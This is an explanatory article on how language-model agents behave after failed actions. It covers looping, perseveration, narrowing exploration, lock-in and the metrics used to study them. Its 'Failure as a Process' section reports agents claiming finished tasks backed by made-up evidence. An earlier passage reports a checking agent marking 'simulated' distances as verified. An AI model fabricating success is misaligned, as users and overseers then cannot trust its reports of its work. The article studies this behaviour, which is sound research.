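# Narrowed Exploration and Repeated Actions in Failing Language-Model Agents

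## What happens after an agent's action fails

A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work on a task in steps. At each step the model writes an action, usually a command or a tool call, and reads the result before writing the next one. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and researchers also test them in text games and simulated workplaces.

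After an action fails, the agent often tries nearly the same thing again. It may rerun the same command, or write a fifth version of a repair after four versions that did nothing. This resembles two effects that psychologists have described. Stress can narrow a person's attention, and in learned helplessness, people or animals that meet failures they cannot control sometimes stop trying even when trying would work. It is unclear whether either effect explains the agent's behavior, because there are simpler explanations for why a program that continues text would repeat itself.

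The best agents now rarely fail on ordinary work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 642 programming tasks, and the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4%. On 51 harder tasks that at least two of five model families had failed to solve, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. So behaviour under repeated failure matters most for smaller, cheaper models and for tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

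### One repair, step by step

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) write in *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, that "an agent is a model plus a harness". The harness is the program that runs the model's actions and assembles the text the model reads next. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes a nearly minimal harness. This harness puts the task in an opening message. The model then issues one command at a time, and the harness appends each command and its result, including any error, to the conversation.

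Suppose an agent of this kind has to fix a failing test in an online shop's code. The test orders $100.00 of goods and expects a total of $107.00 with tax. It fails because someone typed the tax rate as 6.99% instead of 7% in a settings file, but the agent does not know this.

At step 1, the model writes the command that runs the test. The harness runs it and adds the command and its output, "expected 107.00, got 106.99", to the transcript, the growing text of past actions and results. A one-cent gap looks like a rounding error, so at step 2 the model opens the function that adds up the order. At step 3, it writes a command that changes the function's rounding and runs the test again. The output is still 106.99. The harness adds this to the transcript and calls the model for step 4.

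The model now has a longer text in front of it. At the end of that text stand the rounding edit, word for word, and the message showing that the test still fails. These two items together are the failure record. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the whole procedure in one line:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

$C_t$ is the text before step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is the result, and $\oplus$ means "add to the end". Given $C_4$, the model might repeat the same edit, change the rounding another way, search the code for "tax", or stop.

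The transcript is almost all that carries over from one step to the next. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a prompt changes only the context and the activity inside the network. In mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines, the history is "completely linear", so the trajectory (the full sequence of actions and results) is identical to the text that the model reads. If an agent behaves differently after ten failures than after one, the difference therefore has to come through the transcript or through files that the agent has altered. The same limit applies to psychological explanations, so anything resembling stress in an agent at step 20 has to arise from the text of steps 1 to 19.

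A failed action is also different from a failed run. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, calls a faulty step an error and reserves "failure" for the outcome, because agents recover from some errors. If the agent in the shop repair searches for "tax" at step 4, its wrong edit at step 3 will have done little harm.

### How the next action gets picked

A language model has no list of actions to choose from. It takes the text so far and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the decoder (the routine that does the picking) takes one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again until the action is complete. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

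$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature controls how randomly the decoder picks each token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each naming an action: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, their probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. The formula for these probabilities is undefined at zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

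These numbers already produce a good deal of repetition. If the four scores stayed the same for five choices in a row, the agent would look up the order all five times in about 50% of runs at temperature 0.5, 10% at temperature 1 and 2% at temperature 2. This calculation doesn't include any effect of failure, so five identical actions in a log are, on their own, weak evidence that the earlier failures affected the agent.

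In a real run, the scores change because the transcript grows. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding always gives the same string for the same context, but a failed action changes the context, so even an agent at temperature zero can try something new. Whether it does depends on how the failure record changes the scores. In the six small models that Gumaan tested, the failed action became more likely after an error message, although one would expect the opposite.

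Users of the newest commercial models often cannot set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, and an error message in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default value of 1. Experiments that vary temperature have to use models that still allow it, most of which are older or have freely downloadable weights.

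### Looping, perseveration, narrowing and giving up

People tend to call a failing agent "stuck", a word that covers at least four behaviours. The shop repair can illustrate each of them.

Looping is repeating the same text or the same sequence of actions, whatever the cause. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop only if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result as at an earlier step. Rerunning a test is therefore a loop if nothing has changed in between, but not if an edit has changed the test's output. By this measure Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of its runs on a set of long tool-using tasks, and in 57.3% when the harness replaced the older part of the transcript with a summary. Runs with loops also failed more often. Working from summaries, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12%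 of runs without one, although a hard task could easily cause both the loop and the failure.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "step loop" more loosely, as a run of steps that repeats the same action or the same intent without progress. Four different rounding edits would count as a loop under that definition but not under the one in *DeLoop*, so loop rates from different studies don't always measure the same behavior.

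Perseveration, a term from neuropsychology, means continuing with a response after feedback has shown that it does not work. An agent that opens the same file twice has looped but not perseverated, because no feedback had shown that opening the file does not work. An agent that submits the rounding edit again when its transcript already shows the unchanged 106.99 has done both. An agent that writes a new edit each time but still assumes that rounding is at fault perseverates without looping, because it repeats its diagnosis but not its actions.

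This last form seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces where things went wrong in long runs, and in 68 of them the trajectory contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before any symptom appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a sign of trouble, they usually made a new plan or retried, and the typical new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it.

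An agent's exploration narrows when, over time, it tries fewer kinds of action or spreads its actions less evenly among them. Detecting this requires sorting actions into kinds and comparing early steps with late ones. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) sorts the actions of three repair agents into eight kinds: exploring files, locating the fault, searching, reproducing the bug, generating a fix, running tests, refactoring and explaining.

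In one run, the shop agent does nothing but submit the same rounding edit and rerun the test, six times. It repeats itself but does not narrow, because its range of actions was just as small when it started. In another run, the agent lists the files, reads three of them, searches for the word "total", and then writes eight different rounding edits in a row, such as rounding half up, rounding each line of the order, and switching to decimal arithmetic. It never repeats an action, but by the end it is trying only one kind of fix.

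Software that looks for identical commands would catch the six identical edits but miss the eight different ones. OpenCode, one of the coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined, asks the user what to do after three identical calls in a row. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five, and it also uses a language model to check for loops once a run passes thirty turns. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had no automatic detector.

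Failing runs in Bouzenia and Pradel's sample more often contained a series of different edits than the same edit repeated. RepairAgent's successful runs alternated fixes with reading and explaining, while its failing runs often contained four fix attempts in a row. Exact or near-exact repetition was much rarer, making up 11.3% of consecutive pairs of actions in failing runs and 5.3% in successful ones. The sample has only 40 runs per agent, and RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

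A fall in variety can also be sensible. OpenHands, another agent in the same study, spent half of the first fifth of its runs exploring and searching, and three quarters of the last fifth writing fixes, reproducing bugs and running tests. Like a competent programmer, an agent should move from exploration (trying options whose results are still unknown) to exploitation (using what already seems best) once it has found the fault. The shop agent's mistake was to make this shift without reading the settings file. An agent's lock-in is the step after which it stays with one diagnosis. Lock-in is justified if the evidence by then supported that diagnosis.

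Giving up means stopping, or declaring the task impossible, while a workable action is still available. The shop agent gives up if it reports after three edits that the test itself must be wrong. An agent that stops on a truly impossible task has made the right call. At least one system solved each of Dan and colleagues' tasks, so a workable action was available, and giving up does not seem to be the usual way to fail there. For three models with downloadable weights, the median failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much generated text as the median solved run. RepairAgent's failing runs averaged 40 steps, the most its harness allows, against 22 for successful ones. Such averages could still hide a minority of runs that quit early, and a step count does not distinguish giving up from stopping in the mistaken belief that the task is done.

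### Two questions

Testing whether repeated failure changes what agents try requires comparing the mix of actions an agent takes after many failures with the mix the same agent would have produced without them. A log full of rounding edits is not enough, because the agent might have written the same edits if the first had partly worked, or it might have settled on rounding before it ran anything.

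The other question is whether the analogies with stress and learned helplessness predict anything that a plainer explanation does not. The plain-repetition account holds that copying, learned preferences, low randomness and task difficulty explain the behaviour without any emotion-like state. In the shop repair, on this account, copying makes the agent more likely to repeat the wording of the rounding edit once it is in the transcript. The agent also learned in training to treat one-cent gaps as rounding errors, and low randomness turns this mild preference into a near certainty. Task difficulty has a selection effect. An agent that finds the tax rate at step 4 has no time to repeat itself, so the runs long enough to show repetition are mostly the hard ones.

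All of this would make an agent look frustrated. The stress analogy is useful only if it predicts something more, such as that a threatening sentence in the prompt reduces the variety of actions even when the failure record stays the same. The helplessness analogy would have to predict, for example, that failing at an impossible task makes an agent quit a later task it could have solved.

One version of the psychological view concerns distress-like states, which are patterns inside the model that resemble frustration or desperation in their triggers and their effects on behaviour. Researchers can look for these patterns and measure their effects without claiming that the model feels anything.

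## How to measure narrowed search and repeated actions

Researchers usually compare the early and late parts of an agent's log using entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its actions across different types. They also count new and repeated actions and look for the step at which the agent settled on one approach. An agent's search can look narrowed by one of these measures and normal by another.

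### Entropy

Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, applies the standard formula from information theory to agents' logs:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of actions of kind $i$. The entropy is 0 bits if every action is of the same kind. It is highest when all kinds are equally common, at 1 bit for two kinds and 2 bits for four.

Suppose the first ten actions of the shop agent are 4 searches, 3 edits, 2 test runs and 1 file read. The entropy of this window is

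$$0.4(1.32) + 0.3(1.74) + 0.2(2.32) + 0.1(3.32) \approx 1.85 \text{ bits.}$$

Later in the run, a window of ten actions has 7 edits and 3 test runs, which gives an entropy of $0.7(0.51) + 0.3(1.74) \approx 0.88$ bits. The agent has gone from using the equivalent of about 3.6 equally common kinds of action to about 1.8.

Ten actions are a small sample, though. If an agent kept picking at random from the early mix, its windows of ten would average about 1.6 bits, because rare kinds of action often don't appear in so few picks. A fall from 1.85 to 1.6 is therefore not evidence of narrowing. A fall to 0.88 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time in any one window, but a long run has many windows, so a researcher who picks out the lowest may find one that low by chance.

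The result also depends on how the researcher sorts actions into kinds. Counting searches and file reads together as "exploring" lowers the early window's entropy to 1.49 bits and leaves the late window's at 0.88, so the fall shrinks from nearly 1 bit to 0.6. In an extreme case from Arigbabu's own study, two versions of a planning agent, built with different software and running on different models, both scored exactly 2.32 bits. That is the entropy of five steps of five different kinds, and the scores matched because the study recorded every run in the same five-step format.

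Even with a sensible sorting, entropy doesn't reflect what the actions contain. The table compares three invented versions of the shop agent's late window, each with 7 edits and 3 test runs. In the first, the agent submits the same rounding edit seven times. In the second, it writes seven different rounding edits. In the third, it has found the mistyped tax rate and corrects it in seven files, and more of the shop's tests pass with each run.

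| | Same rounding edit, 7 times | 7 different rounding edits | Tax rate corrected in 7 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of action kinds | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Share of distinct actions | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Repeats (same call, same result) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Diagnoses tried | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The share of distinct actions separates the first agent from the other two. In the table, the second agent, which is stuck, and the third, which is nearly finished, differ only in the two repeats. Those repeats are reruns of the test after new edits, which a careful programmer would also do. To tell these two agents apart, we need to know whether the evidence supported the diagnosis, which action counts don't measure.

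High entropy is not a sign of good search either. *The Illusion of Diversity (2026)*, which studies the training of reasoning models, points out that wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so most of a model's attempts will be wrong if it spreads them widely.

Some studies compute diversity across runs rather than within them. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for objects in simulated households, with a new room layout and hiding place in each run. Over all runs, its actions had an entropy of 1.94 bits, and it produced 21 distinct action sequences per 100 runs. An agent that kept explicit estimates of where the object might be had an entropy of 3.11 bits and produced 50 distinct sequences per 100 runs. An agent can score low on such measures because it starts every run the same way, even if its search never narrows during a run. *Don't Mask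 the Environment* (2026) isolates this starting habit by comparing only the first three commands across attempts.

### Exact repeats, near repeats and cycles

Chen and colleagues count a repeated call as a loop only if its result is also the same. They ignore formatting differences between calls but compare results exactly. This can hide real repeats, since a test program may print "1 failed in 0.31s" on one run and "1 failed in 0.29s" on the next. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found similar differences when they replayed recorded coding runs command by command. They wrote 26 rules to mask details such as times and temporary file names, but still only 70 of 94 runs replayed identically.

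Looser definitions allow for small changes. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as a near repeat if an earlier call used the same tool, the two sets of arguments overlap by at least 80%, and the result overlaps by at least 90% with some earlier result. Overlap is the number of tokens the two texts share, divided by the number of different tokens in both. Changing one token in a nine-token search leaves 8 shared out of 10, which just passes. Changing one token in a five-token search leaves 4 out of 6, which does not, so the rule allows less change in short commands than in long ones. The condition on results is useful because a tiny change can be the right one, such as replacing 0.0699 with 0.07 in the shop's settings file.

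A second language model labelled 7,964 calls to check this rule. The rule had flagged 1,307 of them, and the model labelled 96.9% of those as blind retries, so the rule raises few false alarms. The check doesn't show how many repeats the rule missed. The rule would miss all seven of the different rounding edits, because their arguments have little in common.

*CANDID (2026)*, a system for agents that operate a computer's screen, flags clicks that land close to several recent clicks and repeated patterns of two to four actions. *ProcCtrlBench (2026)* counts alternation between two calls as a defect, but it identifies duplicate steps mainly by weak progress, rather than by repetition alone.

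An agent can also be stuck without repeating an exact action. In a task from *Failing to Explore (2026)*, a model queries points on a hidden landscape to find its highest peak. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, often settled early near a lower peak and spent most of its remaining queries on nearby points. Every query was a new number, so a count of exact repeats would be close to zero.

Repeats may also matter less than what an agent leaves undone. Ye and colleagues classified the wasteful behaviour in 183 question-answering runs. Runs with calls that closely matched an earlier call ended in a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% for runs in which a useful clue appeared and the agent never followed it up. Counting repeats would miss these neglected clues, just as it would miss the shop agent's unread settings file.

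### The step at which lock-in occurs

The simplest way to date lock-in is to find the last step at which the agent tried something new. But every finished run has such a step, and the log can't show whether the agent would have tried something else if the run had lasted two more steps.

Shen and colleagues put this to the test by restarting the agent. They took a failed run, rebuilt the exact state of the computer after a given step, handed the agent its transcript up to that point and let it continue with the steps it had left. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of

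$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t],$$

the probability that the agent succeeds given its history $h_t$ after step $t$. If 5 of 8 restarts of the shop agent succeed from step 2 and only 1 of 8 from step 3, then step 3 is probably where the run was lost. The method took an average of 331 restarts for each failed run, and the main results cover 47 runs of one open model, Qwen3.6-27B.

These measurements agree poorly with what readers of the log conclude. The researchers asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of the 47 runs. The models reported no mistake in 26 of their 188 answers and marked a step in the other 162. Only 7 of those steps were where the chance of success dropped most. The researchers tested 95 of the marked steps directly, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of them. A human programmer did little better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps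 that were tested. Reading transcripts to determine when lock-in began is likely to produce errors of this size.

Restarting measures when a run was lost, which is not quite the same as lock-in. An agent that commits early to the right diagnosis has also locked in, but its chance of success rises. The loss can also be gradual, with no single step accounting for half of it.

*When Agents Commit Too Soon (2026)* looks for commitment by running the same task several times and measuring how similar the model's internal activity is across runs at a given step. High similarity suggests that the model has settled on one reading of the task, which may be right or wrong.

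### Why a fall in variety proves little

A successful agent's entropy would often fall too, as it moves from exploring to fixing and testing. So the shop agent's drop from 1.85 to 0.88 bits could come from a run one edit away from success.

Task difficulty is a larger problem, because hard tasks cause both failure and long runs, and long runs give an agent more chances to repeat itself. If an agent had a fixed 2% chance of repeating itself at each step, 18% of its ten-step runs and 64% of its fifty-step runs would contain a repeat. The higher failure rate of looping runs in *DeLoop* is therefore hard to interpret, since Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 10.5 more actions than its loop-free runs.

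Research on coding agents shows that such comparisons can be misleading. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) repeated the comparison on 9,374 runs by 19 agents, all given the same 500 tasks, and found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. But comparing different agents on the same task reversed the result. On the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6.

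The reversed result also has a weakness, because the successful and failed runs now come from different agents, and a stronger agent may do more checking. Still, it shows that length can't be treated as a symptom of failure. In one pair of runs in the study, both agents worked on the same task for 32 steps. The failing agent, running on GPT-4, edited the code at its first step and then alternated edits with failing tests to the end. The successful agent, running on Kimi K2, explored first, but it also tried a series of failed patches before one worked.

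Averaging over many runs can also make search appear to narrow when it doesn't, because only unsolved tasks reach late steps. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks within ten steps, with entropy constant at 1.85 bits, and never solves the other half, where entropy stays at 0.88 bits. Its average entropy is about 1.4 bits in the first ten steps and 0.88 bits after that, even though entropy did not fall in any run.

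An agent may also have fewer good options left. Once the shop agent has read every file that mentions the total, searching for "total" again is pointless, and the agent is right to stop searching. A fair measure would count only the options still worth trying, which requires knowing what they are.

Repeating an action can be sensible when results are noisy. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models a simulated laboratory where a high reading could be luck, so re-testing a promising candidate was good practice. Three of the models re-tested too much, using most of their budget on it, while another trusted single readings too readily in one of the simulated settings. The three that re-tested too much were short of new candidates they thought worth trying, and they re-tested less when the researchers gave them a list of untried ones.

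To attribute narrowing to failure, a study therefore needs two comparisons. One is with successful runs, ideally by the same agent on the same task and at the same step. Such runs are hard to find because a given agent solves most tasks either every time or never. Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, and only 21 tasks had between two and six successes.

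The other comparison is with runs of equal length that had no failures. By step 40, a failing agent's transcript is long as well as full of errors, and the length alone could make the agent repeat itself. To check this, a researcher could give the shop agent forty small changes to make, all of which succeed, and see whether the variety of its actions also falls.

### Exploration errors on a hidden map

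Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, avoid several of these problems by building a world in which they know which moves are useful. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, and at each cell it learns only what is there and which directions are open. Some cells hold tasks, which may require other tasks to be completed first. The agent learns about these requirements only when it reaches a cell that holds a task. To win, it has to complete one goal task within a move limit of three times the number of open cells on the map. The tasks have random four-character names such as D7UX, so the agent can't use general knowledge to guess what comes next.

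At each step, the researchers work out which cells are worth heading for. They call a task pending if the agent knows the task's location and has met its requirements.

| Situation | Cells worth heading for | A bad move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Known but unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is pending | The goal's cell | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are pending, no unvisited cells are known | The pending tasks' cells | Exploitation error |
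| Other tasks are pending, unvisited cells are known | Either | Both |

A move that takes the agent no closer to any of these cells is an error. This isn't enough when useful cells lie in several directions, because an agent could then pace back and forth forever, always getting closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also keep a stale score, which covers the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

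$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

The term $c_t$ counts the closed loops in the agent's path, $e_t$ counts each use of the same connection between cells after the second, and $n_t$ counts each visit to the same cell after the second. If several cells are worth heading for, a move that raises the score is an error.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor, steps up, returns, steps down and returns. The last move is the first error because it puts the agent in the middle cell for the third time. If the agent repeats the sequence, the score rises with every move, from 1 to 2, then 4, then 5.

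In this world, entropy would rank an agent that circles above one that explores. An agent that walks straight down an unexplored corridor uses only one kind of move, for an entropy of 0 bits, and makes no errors. An agent that circles through a block of four cells uses all four directions equally, for the maximum of 2 bits, but discovers nothing after its first lap. The stale score penalizes this circling lightly, rising only at the fourth and eighth moves of two laps.

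The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at temperature zero. Models that made fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often. A linear fit on the logarithm of exploration error explained 94.7% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation error explained 0.6%. Part of this relationship comes from the task's design, because an agent that doesn't explore never finds the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run, but in the second half of a run Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to the goal, while Claude tended to go straight there through cells it had already visited.

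Small changes to the harness made a large difference for two weaker models. A summary added to each turn listed the cells visited, the reachable cells not yet visited, and the tasks ready to complete. All of this information was already in the transcript.

| Model | Harness | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Standard | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
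| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | With summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | With summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

With 27 runs per condition, Gemini's successes rose from 14 to 24 and GPT-4.1's from 17 to 25. Much of what looked like poor exploration seems to have been a failure to keep track of the map. The summary may also have worked as a hint, since a list of unvisited cells could prompt the agent to visit them. A hint alone helped GPT-4.1, whose exploration error fell and success rate rose when one sentence in the prompt told it to prioritise exploration.

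Giving tasks meaningful names had mixed effects. When the names were steps in cooking pasta instead of random codes, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, but it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. These figures come from only four maps.

Park and colleagues warn against ranking models by error rates alone, because each rate depends on the situations an agent's own path led it into. Their study has two further limits for measuring narrowing. The environment offers only legal moves, so no action returns an error message, and the nearest thing to a failure is an empty cell. The error rates are also averages over whole runs. Since the method classifies every move, however, someone could plot errors against the number of empty cells the agent has already met, and compare stretches of equal length with and without empty cells.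 This would be much harder in the shop repair, because nobody has a complete list of the edits and files worth trying.

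## What agents do as their failures accumulate

A failing agent usually keeps working long after its run has gone wrong, often on a single idea. Researchers have documented this in well over a thousand real runs. It is less clear whether the agent's range of actions shrinks during a run, because most studies count repetition over whole runs and don't compare early steps with late ones.

### When a failing run goes wrong

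The most detailed evidence comes from *Failure as a Process*, which collected runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent types commands to do things like build a website or set file permissions. After filtering, 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs on 89 tasks remained. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each failed run in full and decided the final labels.

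The annotators marked when three events occurred in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that determined the outcome. It need not be the first mistake, and the annotators could recognise it only in hindsight. Lock-in is the step after which the agent never got back on track. The agent may not stay with one diagnosis after lock-in, since it can change its mind several times and be wrong each time. The third event is the first visible sign of the decisive error in the agent's results.

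In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had started building in the wrong folder, and it never went back. No error appeared until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had locked in (could no longer recover) by about step 12. The first visible sign of failure came at about step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. Within a single run, the median gap between the error and lock-in was one step, so agents usually had less time to recover than the gap between steps 7 and 12. In 239 runs, though, recovery stayed possible for more than ten steps after the error.

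A typical run here was already lost before any result exposed the mistake. This weakens the stress analogy, because failures would have to come first if their accumulation made an agent commit to a bad approach. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two helpers over 50 rounds and also committed within the first few, sometimes to the worse helper. The argument still has a gap, because the first visible sign concerns only the decisive mistake, and a run can contain earlier errors that the agent did see.

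The annotators traced 30.7% of decisive errors to an unchecked assumption, 24.0% to missing knowledge and only 4.1% to carrying on despite contrary evidence. Perseveration mostly came after an agent had already made a wrong assumption.

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder. Its first four commands all used "sudo", which runs commands with administrator rights, and all failed with the same error, "sudo: not found". The error means only that the program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. At step 4 it said it would manage without sudo, then repeated the command from step 3 word for word. After that it built the folder in its home directory, which was the wrong place. A listing there showed the administrator account as the owner, so the agent probably had the rights it thought it lacked.

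Lock-in is hard to notice while it happens, even for an outside reader. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judge whether the run had already locked in. Its flags were correct 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the cases it should have flagged, and it flagged fewer than one in ten failures before lock-in.

### What agents do after lock-in

For every failed run, the researchers recorded the activity that took up most of the remaining steps.

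| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. The two activities closest to perseveration, repairing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach, dominated 39% of the runs and took up 68% of the steps. Repairing the wrong problem was more common. In these cases, the agent detects that something is wrong but keeps writing new, plausible repairs for a cause that isn't there, as the shop agent did with its eight different rounding edits.

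The study doesn't establish that these agents narrowed their exploration, because it categorizes what they did after lock-in but not before. An agent that repeated one approach for its last 17 steps may have done much the same in its first 12. The figure of 15% for repeating the same approach may also be too low. The researchers excluded runs that timed out or never finished, and agents caught in loops may well have been among them.

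The 18% that stopped include both agents that had good reason to stop and agents that gave up too early. The researchers call a run unrecoverable when no recovery followed, though they note that recovery may still have been possible. An agent that quits cannot recover, so the annotators would tend to place lock-in at or near the step where it quit, even if a workable action remained.

Mistakes alone don't separate failed runs from successful ones, because 71% of successful runs also contained at least one error. Recoveries in those runs took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one of them while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed runs. The researchers conclude that acting on the evidence makes the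 difference. Timing must account for part of the gap, though, because the first sign in a typical failed run came after lock-in, when recovery was no longer possible. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents could respond in time at any step.

### Why made-up success appears at lock-in

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed a result or a finished task and backed the claim with fake evidence. This behaviour began at or after lock-in in 84% of these runs, and its median starting point was the lock-in step. The researchers infer that fabrication is a response to a failure the agent can't repair, rather than its cause.

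That is plausible, but the definition of lock-in would produce some of the same pattern. An agent that starts to fake results has usually stopped working on the real solution, so it doesn't recover, and an annotator looking for the last recoverable moment will tend to choose the step where the faking began. More than half of a typical failed run also comes after lock-in, so even fabrication that started at a random step would usually fall there. Agents also have more reason to fake results late in a run, when they report on their work.

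Applying the restart method of Shen and colleagues just before the first faked result could distinguish between these explanations. If some restarts succeeded, the agent faked a result on a task it could still have solved.

Fabrication also doesn't fit well with the idea that failing agents simply narrow their actions. If an agent spends ten steps on one repair and then invents a test report, it has added a new kind of action to its run, which would increase an entropy measure of variety.

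### Loops in games and online shops

*TIDE* (2026) measures looping more strictly, in five simulated environments whose exact state the researchers could track. They call a sequence of actions a cycle if it brings the environment back to the state it started from. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A cycle becomes a loop when the agent immediately repeats it, and the loop ratio is

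$$\text{LR} = \frac{\text{steps spent in immediately repeated cycles}}{\text{all steps}}$$

One of the environments, FrozenLake, is a grid that the agent crosses while avoiding holes. Suppose the agent steps left and then right, three times over. The first pair of steps is a cycle, which might be harmless exploration. The second and third pairs repeat it, so four of the six steps count toward the loop ratio, which is 67%.

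The table gives the loop ratio, in percent, for six of the seventeen models.

| Model | BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | FrozenLake | Sudoku | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (buying products) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8 | 32.0 | 22.5 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 5.4 | 14.7 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
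| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Larger models in a family looped less in most of the environments, as the researchers conclude, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen and Llama models both looped more than the smaller ones. The strongest models hardly looped at all. How much a model loops also varies by environment. Qwen3-4B spent 32.0% of its steps in loops in FrozenLake and 0.3% in ALFWorld.

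In FrozenLake, agents tended to do worse on tasks where they looped more, although they also did badly on many tasks without looping. The pattern was less clear between models. Qwen3-30B had a loop ratio of 37.7% and solved 61% of the tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B had a loop ratio of 5.4% and solved 12%. Perhaps many of the Llama model's runs ended in a hole before it had time to loop.

*TIDE* links loops to overconfidence, which it measures by the entropy of a model's choice at a single step. Unlike the earlier entropy, which described the mix of actions in a log, this one describes how undecided the model is about its next action. If the shop agent gives 50% probability to another rounding edit, 25% to a search for "tax" and 25% to opening the settings file, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If it gives them 97%, 2% and 1%, the entropy is 0.2 bits. In *TIDE*, this entropy was much lower on loop steps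 than on other steps, so looping models were close to certain about their next action.

The loop could be causing the certainty. Any model that copies would assign a high probability to a sequence that already appears twice in the transcript. The comparison is also between loop steps and other steps regardless of when they occurred, so it can't show that the models became more certain as failures accumulated.

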